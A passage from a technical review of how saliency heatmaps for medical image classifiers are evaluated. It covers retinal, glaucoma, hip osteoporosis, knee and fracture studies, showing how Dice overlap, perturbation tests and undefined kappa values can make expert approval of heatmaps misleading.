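The 52 slices came from at most 17 patients, since the team drew them from a validation group of seven and a test group of ten. Slices from the same eye resemble each other, but the statistical tests treated each slice as a separate case. The differences between heatmap methods for macular degeneration are therefore less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

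Only one ophthalmologist outlined the fluid. The team had already removed two slices on which this ophthalmologist found fluid that the original grader had not recorded. The team acknowledges that it largely neglected disagreement between clinicians.

Specialists' outlines can differ considerably. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three senior retina specialists outlined lesions on the same 51 fundus photographs. The others missed 38% of the lesions that one specialist had marked. The average overlap, measured as the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, was 0.47. For a single pair of outlines, an overlap of 0.47 corresponds to a Dice loss of 1 − (2 × 0.47)/(1 + 0.47) = 0.36. We should not expect a heatmap to match a specialist's outline better than a second specialist does. The three still largely agreed on the severity of the disease, so doctors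 can reach the same diagnosis without agreeing on every lesion.

The IDRiD outlines also contain errors. An independent review described in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026) increased the outlined area of hard exudates by about half and removed artefacts that the original specialists had labelled as haemorrhages. The Dice loss penalises heat on a lesion that the specialists missed. In one photograph, Ayhan and colleagues saw heat on two haemorrhages that nobody had outlined.

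### Why a good map can overlap poorly

A doctor who outlines lesions tries to mark all of them, but a classifier may need only some of them to reach its answer. The retinopathy networks had to separate healthy eyes from those with at least mild disease, and a few microaneurysms can be enough to do that. Their heatmaps tended to highlight microaneurysms and other small lesions, but barely highlighted some large haemorrhages.

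The Dice loss can be very high even when a heatmap shows exactly which lesions a network relied on. According to Van Craenendonck and colleagues, microaneurysms make up 1% of the lesion pixels outlined in IDRiD, while haemorrhages make up 47% and hard exudates 44%. Suppose a network relied only on microaneurysms, and a heatmap coloured all of them and nothing else. It would colour one of every 100 outlined pixels, so its loss would be 1 − (2 × 1)/(1 + 100) = 0.98, almost as bad as the loss of 1 for a heatmap that missed every lesion.

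The same can happen within a single lesion. On the OCT slices, the maps often coloured the boundary of a large pocket of fluid but not the inside. For a pocket of 10 × 10 pixels, a map that colours only the 36 pixels along the edge has a loss of 1 − 72/136 = 0.47. The loss is the same whether the network recognised the fluid by its boundary or the method just highlighted edges.

Van Craenendonck and colleagues consider Dice unsuitable for heatmaps, partly because a heatmap only needs to point to the right region, not trace its outline. They laid a 10 × 10 grid over each photograph, gave rare lesion types more weight, and measured what fraction of the 15 hottest cells were also among the 15 cells with the most weighted lesion area. The average fraction ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 across their combinations of network and heatmap method. This measure penalizes small lesions and rough maps less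 than Dice does, but it still counts any reliance on tissue outside the outlines as an error.

A network can rely on such tissue and still perform well. Alghamdi and colleagues trained a transformer-based network to detect four types of lesion, with a separate attention map for each type. In one version, they also trained the attention to fall on the outlined lesions. Without that extra training, the network detected lesions only slightly less well, but its attention moved to regions outside the lesions that still raised the prediction. A transformer's patches exchange information, so the evidence for a haemorrhage can end up in patches outside it.

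*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats experts' annotations as only a proxy for what a model relies on, and measures heatmaps' overlap with the annotations separately from the effect of removing regions.

### What replaces the missing patch

Perturbation tests avoid the assumption that a network should rely on the same parts of an image as doctors do, but they have to replace the removed patch with something. As with occlusion maps, the network's output may then fall only because the altered image looks unnatural.

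Ayhan and colleagues subtracted the effect of random removal, which only partly corrects for this. Much of an OCT slice is dark background, and noise there may disturb the network less than noise across the retinal layers. Removing the areas marked by a map that coloured the retina indiscriminately might therefore have more effect than removing random areas.

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues measured how much it matters what replaces a deleted patch. They tested four deletion methods, three of which filled the gap with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations, so no strange pixels enter the network. The table shows the model's average confidence, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through all the layers and weights it by gradients.

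| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best maps barely beat random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three were clearly better than random. The "black" and "white" values were outside the brightness range of the test scans, and the team thinks such unnatural images hid the differences between methods. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that none of the heatmaps was informative.

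The ranking of the methods can change as well. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested four combinations of network and heatmap method on images of silicon wafers. A small vision transformer ranked first, with a score of 0.221 (lower is better), when the removed areas were filled with zeros, but third, with a score of 0.693, when they were filled with a blurred copy of the image.

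Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking as the most principled choice, but it works only for transformers. The retinal networks in the 2021 study were convolutional, so researchers would have to try several replacements and check whether the ranking holds.

The breast MRI study also found that a heatmap can score worse when it isn't specific to one diagnosis. The classifier chose between no lesion, benign and malignant. When the team merged the Grad-CAM maps for all three into one, the score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order. The merged version also handled negative gradients differently, which may account for some of the change. HiResCAM's score hardly changed, so the effect depends on the method.

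### Glaucoma, which has no lesion to outline

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. In a fundus photograph, this appears as a larger hollow at the centre of the optic disc and a thinner rim around it, with no separate lesion to outline. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues therefore divided the disc into six sectors and counted everything outside it as background (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023). For each heatmap, they kept the pixels at least 75% as hot as the hottest one and recorded which region contained the largest share of them.

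The team trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures, and planned to use nine attribution methods. Before comparing the maps with medical criteria, they changed the labels of half the training photographs and retrained the networks. For two architectures, the Guided Backpropagation maps still resembled the originals, with correlations of up to 0.75. The team dropped Guided Backpropagation, which Ayhan and colleagues recommend, and Score-CAM before the main comparison. Guided Backpropagation had passed the weight randomisation test run by Ayhan and colleagues, perhaps because they compared totals for whole sectors instead of individual pixels.

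Early glaucoma mostly thins the lower and upper parts of the rim on the temporal side (nearer the temple). In test photographs that the networks classified as glaucoma, the middle temporal sector was the hottest region in 23% of maps, the lower temporal sector in 17%, the background in 17% and the upper temporal sector in only 10%. This partly agrees with the medical criteria, but the agreement was weaker on photographs from other collections. In one of them, the background was most often the hottest region, at 28% of maps, but the networks' diagnoses there were little better than guessing, so the maps could not have shown a sound basis for them.

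The background's importance is hard to interpret. Sigut and colleagues note that nerve fibres outside the disc may carry real signs of glaucoma, and that networks may respond to texture across the whole image. But they did not adjust for the size of the regions, and a larger region will contain the hottest pixels more often by chance. The heatmap methods also disagreed about the same network. Plain gradient maps had a typical correlation of 0.94 with SmoothGrad maps but only 0.40 with Integrated Gradients, and Grad-CAM and occlusion correlated weakly with all the other methods. The figures for each sector average over all these methods. Without a removal test, they cannot show whether the networks relied on the background or some of the maps were wrong.

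## Two orthopaedic surgeons approve all 101 heatmaps of a hip model

In osteoporosis the bone loses mineral throughout, so, as with glaucoma, there is no separate lesion for a doctor to outline. On a radiograph, the bone's outer shell (the cortex) looks thinner, and the lattice of fine struts inside it (the trabeculae) looks sparser. Doctors normally diagnose osteoporosis with DXA, a scan that measures bone density using X-rays of two energies. The resulting T-score is how many standard deviations the patient's bone density is above or below the average for young adults, and a score of −2.5 or lower counts as osteoporosis.

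DXA is expensive and hard to obtain in many developing countries. In *Prediction of osteoporosis from simple hip radiography using deep learning algorithm*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a network to predict the DXA diagnosis from an ordinary hip radiograph. Two orthopaedic surgeons then checked its heatmaps and approved every one.

### The network and the review

The team collected 1,001 hip radiographs of women aged 55 or over at a hospital in Seoul. About half of the women had osteoporosis. The team trained the model on 800 images, used 100 to choose the final version and tested it on the other 101. The model was a VGG16 network with an added "non-local" component, which uses information from the whole image to compute the features at each position.

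Jang and colleagues made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each of the 101 test images. The two surgeons independently judged, yes or no, whether the heat followed both the cortex and the trabecular pattern of the upper femur, and both answered yes for every image. The team reported this as perfect agreement (kappa 1.000) and took the maps as a sign that the model was valid.

They also tested the network on 117 radiographs from another university hospital.

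| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 101 | 117 |
| With osteoporosis | 56 | 86 |
| Sensitivity (osteoporosis correctly detected) | 91.1% | 83.7% |
| Specificity (absence correctly recognised) | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| AUC | 0.867 | 0.700 |
| Wrong predictions | 19 | 33 |
| Heatmaps judged appropriate | all | all |

At the other hospital, the network diagnosed osteoporosis in 19 of the 31 people who did not have it. Its predictions were correct for 84 of the 117 radiographs, while diagnosing osteoporosis every time would have been correct for 86. The specificity is uncertain because it comes from only 31 people, and an AUC of 0.700 means that the network's scores still separated people with and without osteoporosis better than chance. But the performance was clearly worse than in Seoul, and the heatmaps did not reveal this. The article does not report who judged the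 second set of heatmaps.

### Why approval was likely

Before training, a doctor cropped every radiograph by hand to roughly the region that DXA measures. The crop ran from the roof of the hip socket to the lower edge of the lesser trochanter, a bony bump on the inner side of the femur. This sensible precaution removed side markers and other distractions that the network might have used, but it also left little except the femur for a heatmap to highlight.

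The surgeons' criterion was also easy to meet. The upper femur consists of trabecular bone inside a cortex, so a large warm patch on the bone will usually cover some of each. Grad-CAM's patches are too coarse to trace a thin line of cortex or single trabeculae, and the article does not say how closely a map had to follow these structures to be approved. The surgeons could answer only yes or no, so a map that roughly covered the bone could get the same answer as one that followed it closely.

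The reviewers' initials, KCH and YPW, match those of Chul-Ho Kim and Pil Whan Yoon, two of the article's six authors, with the family name first. People who worked on a model have a reason to hope that its heatmaps look good, and the article mentions no blinding to the predictions or the true diagnoses. The two may still have judged carefully, and outside surgeons might well have approved the same maps.

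This was a small, informal expert review without blinding, comparison maps or a criterion that the maps could readily fail. A few control maps would have made it more informative. The team could have mixed in Grad-CAM maps from a randomised copy of the network, or painted a warm blob in the middle of some crops. If the surgeons had approved those too, their approval of the real maps would have meant very little.

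### Kappa when both raters always say yes

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which they gave the same answer. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own proportion of yeses but handed them out at random. If one rater says yes to a share a of the items and the other to a share b, then

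Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term is the chance that both say yes, and the second is the chance that both say no.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes two cases that show how much the proportion of yeses affects kappa. In the first, two raters agree on 85 of 100 items and each says yes about half the time, so Pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. In the second, they agree on 90 of 100 items, but each says yes 95 times, so Pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = −0.05. The second pair agreed more often than the first, but slightly less often than expected if each rater had assigned 95 yeses at random.

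Jang's surgeons both said yes every time, so a and b are both 1. Then Pₑ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and

κ = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1) = 0/0

which has no value. Nor is there a natural value to fill in, as small changes to the surgeons' answers show.

| Answers on 101 maps | Pₒ | Pₑ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve all | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| One surgeon rejects one map | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Each rejects one map, but not the same one | 0.980 | 0.980 | −0.01 |
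| Both reject the same map | 1 | 0.980 | 1 |

The surgeons would have had to reject at least one map, and agree on which to reject, for kappa to equal 1. They rejected none, so the reported 1.000 can only be another way of saying that they gave identical answers.

Other measures of agreement are still defined here. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible answers, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. When everyone says yes, q is 1, so chance agreement is 0 and AC1 is 1.

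Zec and colleagues' own example shows why switching to AC1 would not make the hip review stronger evidence. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by design, and most of their answers were "parallel", the most common type. Kappa was only 0.230, while AC1 was 0.781. Zec and colleagues attribute the many "parallel" answers partly to the evaluators' lack of expertise in recognising the rarer designs, so AC1 was high even though some of the agreement came from people defaulting to the usual answer.

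In a heatmap review, the missing kappa value is a useful warning. Reviewers need to see some bad maps before a study can show whether they can tell good maps from bad ones, and no formula can make up for leaving the bad ones out. Statisticians often treat this behaviour of kappa as a defect, and it can be one when nearly all the items really do belong in one category.

### Approved heatmaps for wrong predictions

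The surgeons approved all 101 maps, including the 19 from wrong predictions. The network had wrongly diagnosed osteoporosis in 14 of these women and missed it in the other five. The surgeons were therefore as likely to approve a map when the prediction was wrong as when it was right (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a doctor could not have used their approval to pick out the errors.

Jang and colleagues write that the maps for false positives and false negatives also matched the cortex and trabeculae, "which indicates the validity of our classification model". But if good maps accompany every error, a good map cannot be a reason to believe a prediction.

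It would also be wrong to conclude that the maps were unfaithful. A network can base its output on the right part of a bone and still get the diagnosis wrong, as a doctor can. Such errors are especially likely here because the diagnosis depends on a T-score cut-off. The bones of a woman with a T-score of −2.4 may look almost the same as those of a woman with −2.6, but only the second woman has osteoporosis. The average T-score in the study was −2.2, so many of the women were probably close to the cut-off.

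Osteoporosis also affects the whole upper femur, so the relevant region is the same in a healthy hip and a diseased one. The surgeons judged whether the heatmaps highlighted the right region, but the network's mistakes may have been about bone density. Even if every heatmap had shown exactly what the network relied on, the surgeons could not have told right predictions from wrong ones by judging the region.

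The approvals are some evidence that the network was not relying on an object outside the femur, although the cropping had already made such reliance unlikely. They are little help in ruling out shortcuts that would appear as heat on the bone. Jang and colleagues note that X-ray exposure was not standardised, so the relative brightness of bone and soft tissue may vary between images. They could not train the network until they added the non-local component, which gave it information from the whole image. That component can also bring information from elsewhere in the image into a position over the femur, so heat there does not necessarily mean that the evidence came from the bone.

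A network that partly relied on exposure might produce the same approved maps but do badly at a hospital with different X-ray machines. Nobody tested whether this happened. Jang and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the general difficulty of transferring a network to new data. That is plausible, but it does not establish what the network had learned in Seoul.

### Faulting a rival by its heatmaps

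Jang and colleagues also used heatmaps to criticise a competing model. In *Deep Learning for Osteoporosis Classification Using Hip Radiographs and Patient Clinical Covariates*, Yamamoto, Sukegawa and colleagues (2020) trained five types of network on 1,131 hip radiographs from a Japanese hospital. The best AUC was 0.920 from the image alone and 0.937 when the network also received the patient's age, sex, body mass index and history of hip fracture. The heatmaps highlighted areas of shading around the lesser trochanter, some of which seemed to lie outside the bone.

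Jang and colleagues objected that this heat missed the cortex and trabeculae and did not match the region that DXA measures. They presented their own study as the first to combine acceptable accuracy with appropriate heatmaps. Their objection shows that a map could fail their criterion, but they were judging a rival's published examples and knew whose they were.

The two teams also used different attribution methods. Yamamoto's maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so the odd location could come from the method as well as from the network. Heat on soft tissue isn't necessarily a sign of a bad model, because body weight is related to osteoporosis risk and a radiograph contains some information about a patient's build.

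Yamamoto and colleagues, by contrast, describe their heatmaps as "purely for reference". They suggest that the network may use areas outside the femur because nobody trained it to locate anything, and they stress that the prediction is correct. This is too relaxed, since a correct prediction may rest on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Their higher AUC does not settle the dispute either. They included men, and 63% of the hips in their data were classed as fractured, so the two test sets are not comparable.

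A perturbation test would have been more useful to both teams. They could have covered the soft tissue near the lesser trochanter in one set of images and the femoral cortex in the other to see whether each network's score depended on what its heatmap highlighted.

### Right place, wrong answer in eye scans

Wen, Sorenson and Ehrlich (2021) noticed the same problem in their work on OCT scans. In *ReLaX*, they complained that earlier heatmaps varied little between correct and incorrect classifications, which makes them a poor guide to how certain a prediction is. They added that human approval of a heatmap does not ensure that the model is behaving correctly, because heatmaps can be vague and human judgement can be subjective.

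One of the studies they had in mind was *Classification of optical coherence tomography images using a capsule network* (Tsuji, Hirose and colleagues, 2020), whose network classified 996 of 1,000 scans correctly. Ophthalmologists confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the places they would look at, and the team concluded that it had trained the model accurately, "at least qualitatively". The network misclassified the other four scans as choroidal neovascularisation, and their heatmaps also highlighted the places that ophthalmologists examine.

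How Tsuji and colleagues made the maps helps to explain this. They averaged 256 feature maps of 6 × 6 cells and stretched the result over the scan. Unlike Grad-CAM, a plain average doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so a scan would get the same map whichever disease the network predicted. Each cell also covered a block about 85 pixels wide. Such a map can show roughly where the network detected features, but not why the network misclassified drusen as abnormal vessels.

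Wen and colleagues tried to make heatmaps better at revealing errors. They used a second network to divide each scan into retinal layers and calculated what share of the Grad-CAM heat fell on each layer. A scan whose shares differed greatly from the average for its predicted diagnosis would go to a doctor for review. Their classifier made only two errors on 968 scans, and the heat was spread widely in both misclassified scans.

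The first error, a swollen macula that the network classified as normal, stood out because the share of heat on the innermost layer was 5.8 standard deviations above the average for correctly classified normal scans. The second, drusen mistaken for choroidal neovascularisation, was within 1.8 standard deviations of the average on every layer. A rule strict enough to catch it would also have flagged some correct diagnoses. Wen and colleagues nevertheless write that the model's mistakes do not go undetected, which two errors are too few to establish.

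A sensible heatmap does not rule out an error, though strange heatmaps may accompany some errors. *Interpretable detection of epiretinal membrane from optical coherence tomography* includes a scan that the network misclassified even though the heatmap marks the membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina. The network classified the neighbouring slices correctly. In *Evaluation of Transfer Learning with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Screening Osteoporosis*, a study of dental radiographs, the maps for correct predictions highlighted the lower border of the jaw. The maps for the two wrong predictions shown highlighted the middle of the jaw or a ghost image of the hyoid, a bone in the neck.

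### Knee heatmaps in 2026

Three 2026 studies of knee radiographs treat their heatmaps very differently. In *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning*, Raza, Abbas and Hanif (2026) trained a network to grade osteoarthritis on a five-step scale from healthy to severe. The network was 93.9% accurate on its own test set and 86.2% accurate on radiographs from another study.

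Two musculoskeletal radiologists, with 8 and 11 years' experience since certification, reviewed heatmaps for 150 test images, 30 from each grade. They judged whether the heat overlapped the joint, whether the map was anatomically plausible and whether it was relevant to the assigned grade. The heatmaps included Grad-CAM maps and the network's attention weights, which resemble those in Google's retinal study.

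| | Grad-CAM | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Heat on the joint | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| Clinically relevant | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.70 |

As reported, this review is better than the one in Seoul. The radiologists judged 26 of the 150 Grad-CAM maps not to be clinically relevant, so maps could fail the criterion. Because they rejected some maps, kappa can be calculated, and its value of 0.76 suggests that they largely agreed on which ones to reject. A third, more senior specialist settled the disagreements that remained after discussion.

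But Raza and colleagues do not report the ratings separately for right and wrong predictions. Given its accuracy for each grade, the network probably misgraded about 11 of the 150 knees. Heatmaps might help to catch errors if the radiologists rejected most of the ones for those knees, but if they approved them as often as the rest, the result would resemble Jang's.

The figures themselves are also open to doubt. Directly after them, the article states that if expert review or reference annotations are not available, "these results must remain unfilled", which reads like a leftover drafting instruction. Elsewhere the article describes its observations about the heatmaps as qualitative until expert validation is complete. It also gives pointing-game scores without explaining who marked the regions needed to compute them. This doesn't prove that the review never took place, but the percentages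 need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

Sangula and Ibrahim (2026), in *OsteoNet-X*, report no expert review, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that no radiologists formally validated the heatmaps. Their system classifies knees as normal, osteoporotic or in between, and they report 97.1% accuracy from a collection of only 240 radiographs. They observe that the Grad-CAM maps highlight the joint and the surrounding bone, and present this as additional evidence that the model is reliable. But as in the hip study, the system first crops each image to the joint, so heat on the joint is not surprising.

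An earlier version of the system, trained as if the data were spread across several hospitals, was only 50.5% accurate. Sangula and Ibrahim write that this version's Grad-CAM heatmaps also concentrated on the relevant bone. They thus describe the heatmaps the same way for a model that was right about half the time and for one that was almost always right, although they did not intend the comparison.

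Bao, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured MOAKS-based MRI features for predicting medial joint space narrowing progression*, conclude much less from their maps. They predicted which knees would lose joint space over four years, and one of their models combined a radiograph with specialists' scores of MRI scans. They showed four Grad-CAM maps for the radiograph part, chosen by a fixed rule rather than for their appeal. From the predictions of narrowing, they took the correct one and the mistaken one with the highest probability of narrowing, and from the predictions of no narrowing, the correct one and the mistaken one with the lowest.

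The heat lay near the centre of the joint in the two correct cases and further out in the two errors. Bao and colleagues call the maps only a "qualitative sanity check". They note that four cases cannot establish a stable pattern and that the maps leave out the MRI scores. Their test set contained 428 knees, so they or others could check whether this difference holds across all the model's errors.

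## Fracture heatmaps: agreement with the fracture site and stability

A fracture is usually in one place, so a heatmap meant to explain a fracture diagnosis can be plainly wrong. If the left hip is broken and the heat is on the right, a surgeon can see the mistake at a glance. Osteoporosis, by contrast, affects the whole upper femur, so Jang's surgeons could approve any map that roughly covered the bone. With fractures, doctors can also mark the site beforehand, which lets researchers measure how well the heat matches it. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* had no such marks, so it could not measure this and treats its Grad-CAM regions as approximate and unvalidated.

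### Two studies of broken hips

In *Application of a deep learning algorithm for detection and visualization*, Cheng, Ho and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to detect hip fractures on radiographs of the whole pelvis. On 100 further radiographs, half of which showed a hip fracture, the network found 49 of the 50 fractures and raised eight false alarms. A radiologist compared 49 Grad-CAM heatmaps with the original images and found that 47 (95.9%) highlighted the fracture site. Of the remaining two, one highlighted the opposite hip and one was hotter over the iliac bone, the broad upper part of the pelvis.

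This is better evidence than the approvals in Seoul, although each image contained two hips, so colouring one at random would have been right about half the time. The result also counts against the possibility that the network was only recognising old bones. That could have worked fairly well, because in the data that Cheng and colleagues used to build the network, patients with a hip fracture were aged 72 on average and the others 45. But both hips of an old person look old, so age would not explain why the heat was on the broken one.

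It is less clear what the network responded to at the fracture site. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have used the alignment of the femur, or swelling and bleeding in the soft tissue, instead of the break itself. They also seem to have reviewed only the maps for fractures that the network detected correctly, since they reviewed 49 maps and the network correctly detected 49 fractures. If the maps for the eight false alarms also highlighted a hip, a doctor would have seen convincing evidence of a fracture that did not exist.

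Sato, Takegami and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents*, used a larger collection of 5,242 pelvic radiographs from three Japanese hospitals. They split each radiograph into one image of the broken hip and one of the other hip. Both images come from the same patient and the same X-ray machine, so neither age nor hospital predicts the label, an advantage the article does not mention. One shortcut remained, because metal in the hip was a reliable sign of "no fracture". The unbroken hip contained an implant in 452 cases, and the team had excluded fractures around implants.

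Sato and colleagues' network was 96.1% accurate on 1,000 test images. To check its Grad-CAM maps, they randomly picked 40 correctly classified images, 20 with a fracture and 20 without. The hottest area matched the fracture site in all 20 fracture images. In 19 of the 20 images without a fracture, the hottest area was away from the usual fracture areas, and in the remaining one it was on the greater trochanter, the bony bump on the outer side of the femur. They report this as 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity for Grad-CAM.

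The images without a fracture make this check more informative. A map that always highlighted the hip would have matched most of the fractures but failed on all 20 unbroken hips, so the maps did change with the image. The check cannot show whether the heat followed the fracture or only the network's answer, because the answer was correct in all 40 cases. A few false alarms would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

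The article also does not specify which output the maps for unbroken hips explain. If they explain a "no fracture" output, heat away from the femoral neck is rather odd, since a doctor rules out a fracture by checking that the neck is intact.

One person assessed the maps, and their initials match those of the lead author, who had also helped decide which hips were broken. They reassessed the maps two weeks later and gave the same answers, but the resulting kappa of 1.0 measures one surgeon's consistency, not agreement between surgeons.

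### Residents reading with the system

Sato and colleagues also tested whether the system helped doctors. Thirty-one residents, all within two years of leaving medical school, looked at 300 of the test images. For each image, they first decided on their own whether there was a fracture, then answered again after the system added its heatmap.

| | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 91.2% |
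| Sensitivity | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Specificity | 88.7% | 93.4% |

First-year residents gained about nine percentage points in accuracy and second-year residents about five, which left the two groups almost level. The heatmap may not explain this improvement. The residents always gave their second answer after a second look, which might have helped a little even without the system. They could also infer the network's answer from the map, since heat on the upper femur usually meant "fracture". The team had told them beforehand how accurate the system was, so following it would have been sensible, and they would have done better by always copying it. Sato and colleagues say it is unclear how much the heatmap contributed.

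The more recent *MSK-LLaVA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had a better design but the same limitation. Three physicians with less than a year of emergency experience read 116 sets of bone radiographs twice, three weeks apart. In random order, they read them once with a written AI report and Grad-CAM maps and once without either. Their accuracy in detecting fractures was 88.2% without this help and 94.3% with it. The physicians received the report and maps together, so the study cannot show what the maps added.

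### Four criteria for upper-limb radiographs

Cheng and Sato each examined one heatmap method on one trained network. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, examined six methods and asked four things of each:

- Localisation: does the heat match the places that radiologists mark?
- Repeatability: does the map stay similar when developers train the same type of network again?
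- Reproducibility: does it stay similar with a different type of network?
- Sensitivity to weights: does it change when random numbers replace the learned weights?

The radiographs came from MURA, a Stanford collection in which each examination is labelled normal or abnormal. The published results combine fractures with other abnormalities, such as metal implants and arthritis.

The team had described its set-up in an earlier conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms*. The team set aside a test set of 1,276 radiographs, half of them abnormal, from the 40,561 in MURA, and used the rest to develop two common convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. Three specialist musculoskeletal radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities, and a pixel counted as abnormal if at least two of them had boxed it.

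The methods included Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Smooth Integrated Gradients averages the Integrated Gradients maps of several noisy copies of the image. XRAI also starts from Integrated Gradients but highlights whole regions instead of single pixels.

The measure of localisation was the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Imagine highlighting the pixels one at a time, starting with the hottest. At every step,

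precision = highlighted pixels inside the boxes / all highlighted pixels

recall = highlighted pixels inside the boxes / all pixels inside the boxes

The AUPRC is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of the image inside the boxes. The team measured repeatability and reproducibility with intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area.

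| Criterion | Lowest method | Highest method | Radiologists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation (AUPRC) | SmoothGrad, 0.438 | XRAI, 0.590 | 0.816 |
| Repeatability (IoU) | SmoothGrad, 0.427 | Integrated Gradients, 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility (IoU) | SmoothGrad, 0.250 | XRAI, 0.502 | 0.613 |
| Sensitivity to weights | Smooth Integrated Gradients failed | the other five passed | |

No method met all four criteria. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend caution, and rigorous evaluation of heatmaps before anyone uses them in a clinic.

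The methods fell short of the radiologists' standard by very different amounts. Two regions of equal size share 76% of their area at an IoU of 0.613, 71% at 0.551 and only 40% at 0.250. Integrated Gradients, at 0.551, was therefore not far behind the radiologists on repeatability. On localisation, even the best method was well below them.

The earlier abstract also shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure. It used AUROC (the AUC used for diagnoses, applied to pixels), and the methods scored between 0.755 and 0.863, which the team called reasonable localisation. The randomisation results changed even more between versions. Only the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Smooth Integrated Gradients passed in the abstract, whereas every method except Smooth Integrated Gradients passed in the journal version. Both versions conclude that no method meets every criterion, but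 a developer should not choose a method based on a single pass.

### The chest studies behind the criteria

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) set out the four criteria in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight methods on chest radiographs, using one dataset for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and another for pneumonia. All eight failed at least one criterion.

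For comparison in their localisation test, they averaged all the outlines that experts had drawn in the training and validation images and used the result as a "heatmap" for every test patient. This average map contains no information about the patient or the network. They also trained networks specifically to locate the disease, using experts' outlines or boxes.

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
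|---|---|---|
| Lowest heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of experts' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Highest heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI was significantly better than the average map, which was the same for every patient. For pneumonia, the other seven methods located the disease less well than this map did. With SmoothGrad and Smooth Integrated Gradients, maps from a network with random weights matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did. Neither hip study made such a comparison, though Sato's unbroken hips partly served as one.

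Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate an abnormality train a network to do that. This is good advice for a clinic, but the comparison is a little unfair as a test of explanations, because a classifier may rely on something outside the outlines. The team gives the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax.

XRAI located disease best in both collections but failed the randomisation test in both. Guided Backpropagation passed in both, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps hardly changed after randomisation. The scoring may explain this. Arun and colleagues compared the maps after randomising the entire network, so a method that is insensitive only to the later layers could still pass. To pass, a map also had to resemble the original less than maps of two different patients resemble each other. That is a hard standard for methods with speckled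 maps, because their maps of different patients already have little in common.

To test repeatability, the team trained the same type of network twice and compared the two maps of each image using SSIM, where 1 means identical. On the pneumothorax images, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176. Two separately trained locating networks scored 0.976.

More recent work on chest radiographs found similar results for localisation. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a benchmark of 520 findings that radiologists had also been asked to locate. The radiologists placed their point inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time, while the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside it for 57.5% of the findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer. Accuracy varied greatly with the type of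 finding. With the convolutional network, the hottest point was on the heart in 96% of enlarged-heart cases at the hospital where the network was trained, but on the thickened lung lining in only 5% of cases with that finding in Vietnam. An enlarged heart is hard to miss, and the same may be true of a displaced hip fracture.

### Does adversarial training help?

Some researchers have tried to improve the network through adversarial training instead of changing the heatmap method. An adversarial attack changes an image very slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Training on such images should discourage the network from relying on faint patterns that people cannot see.

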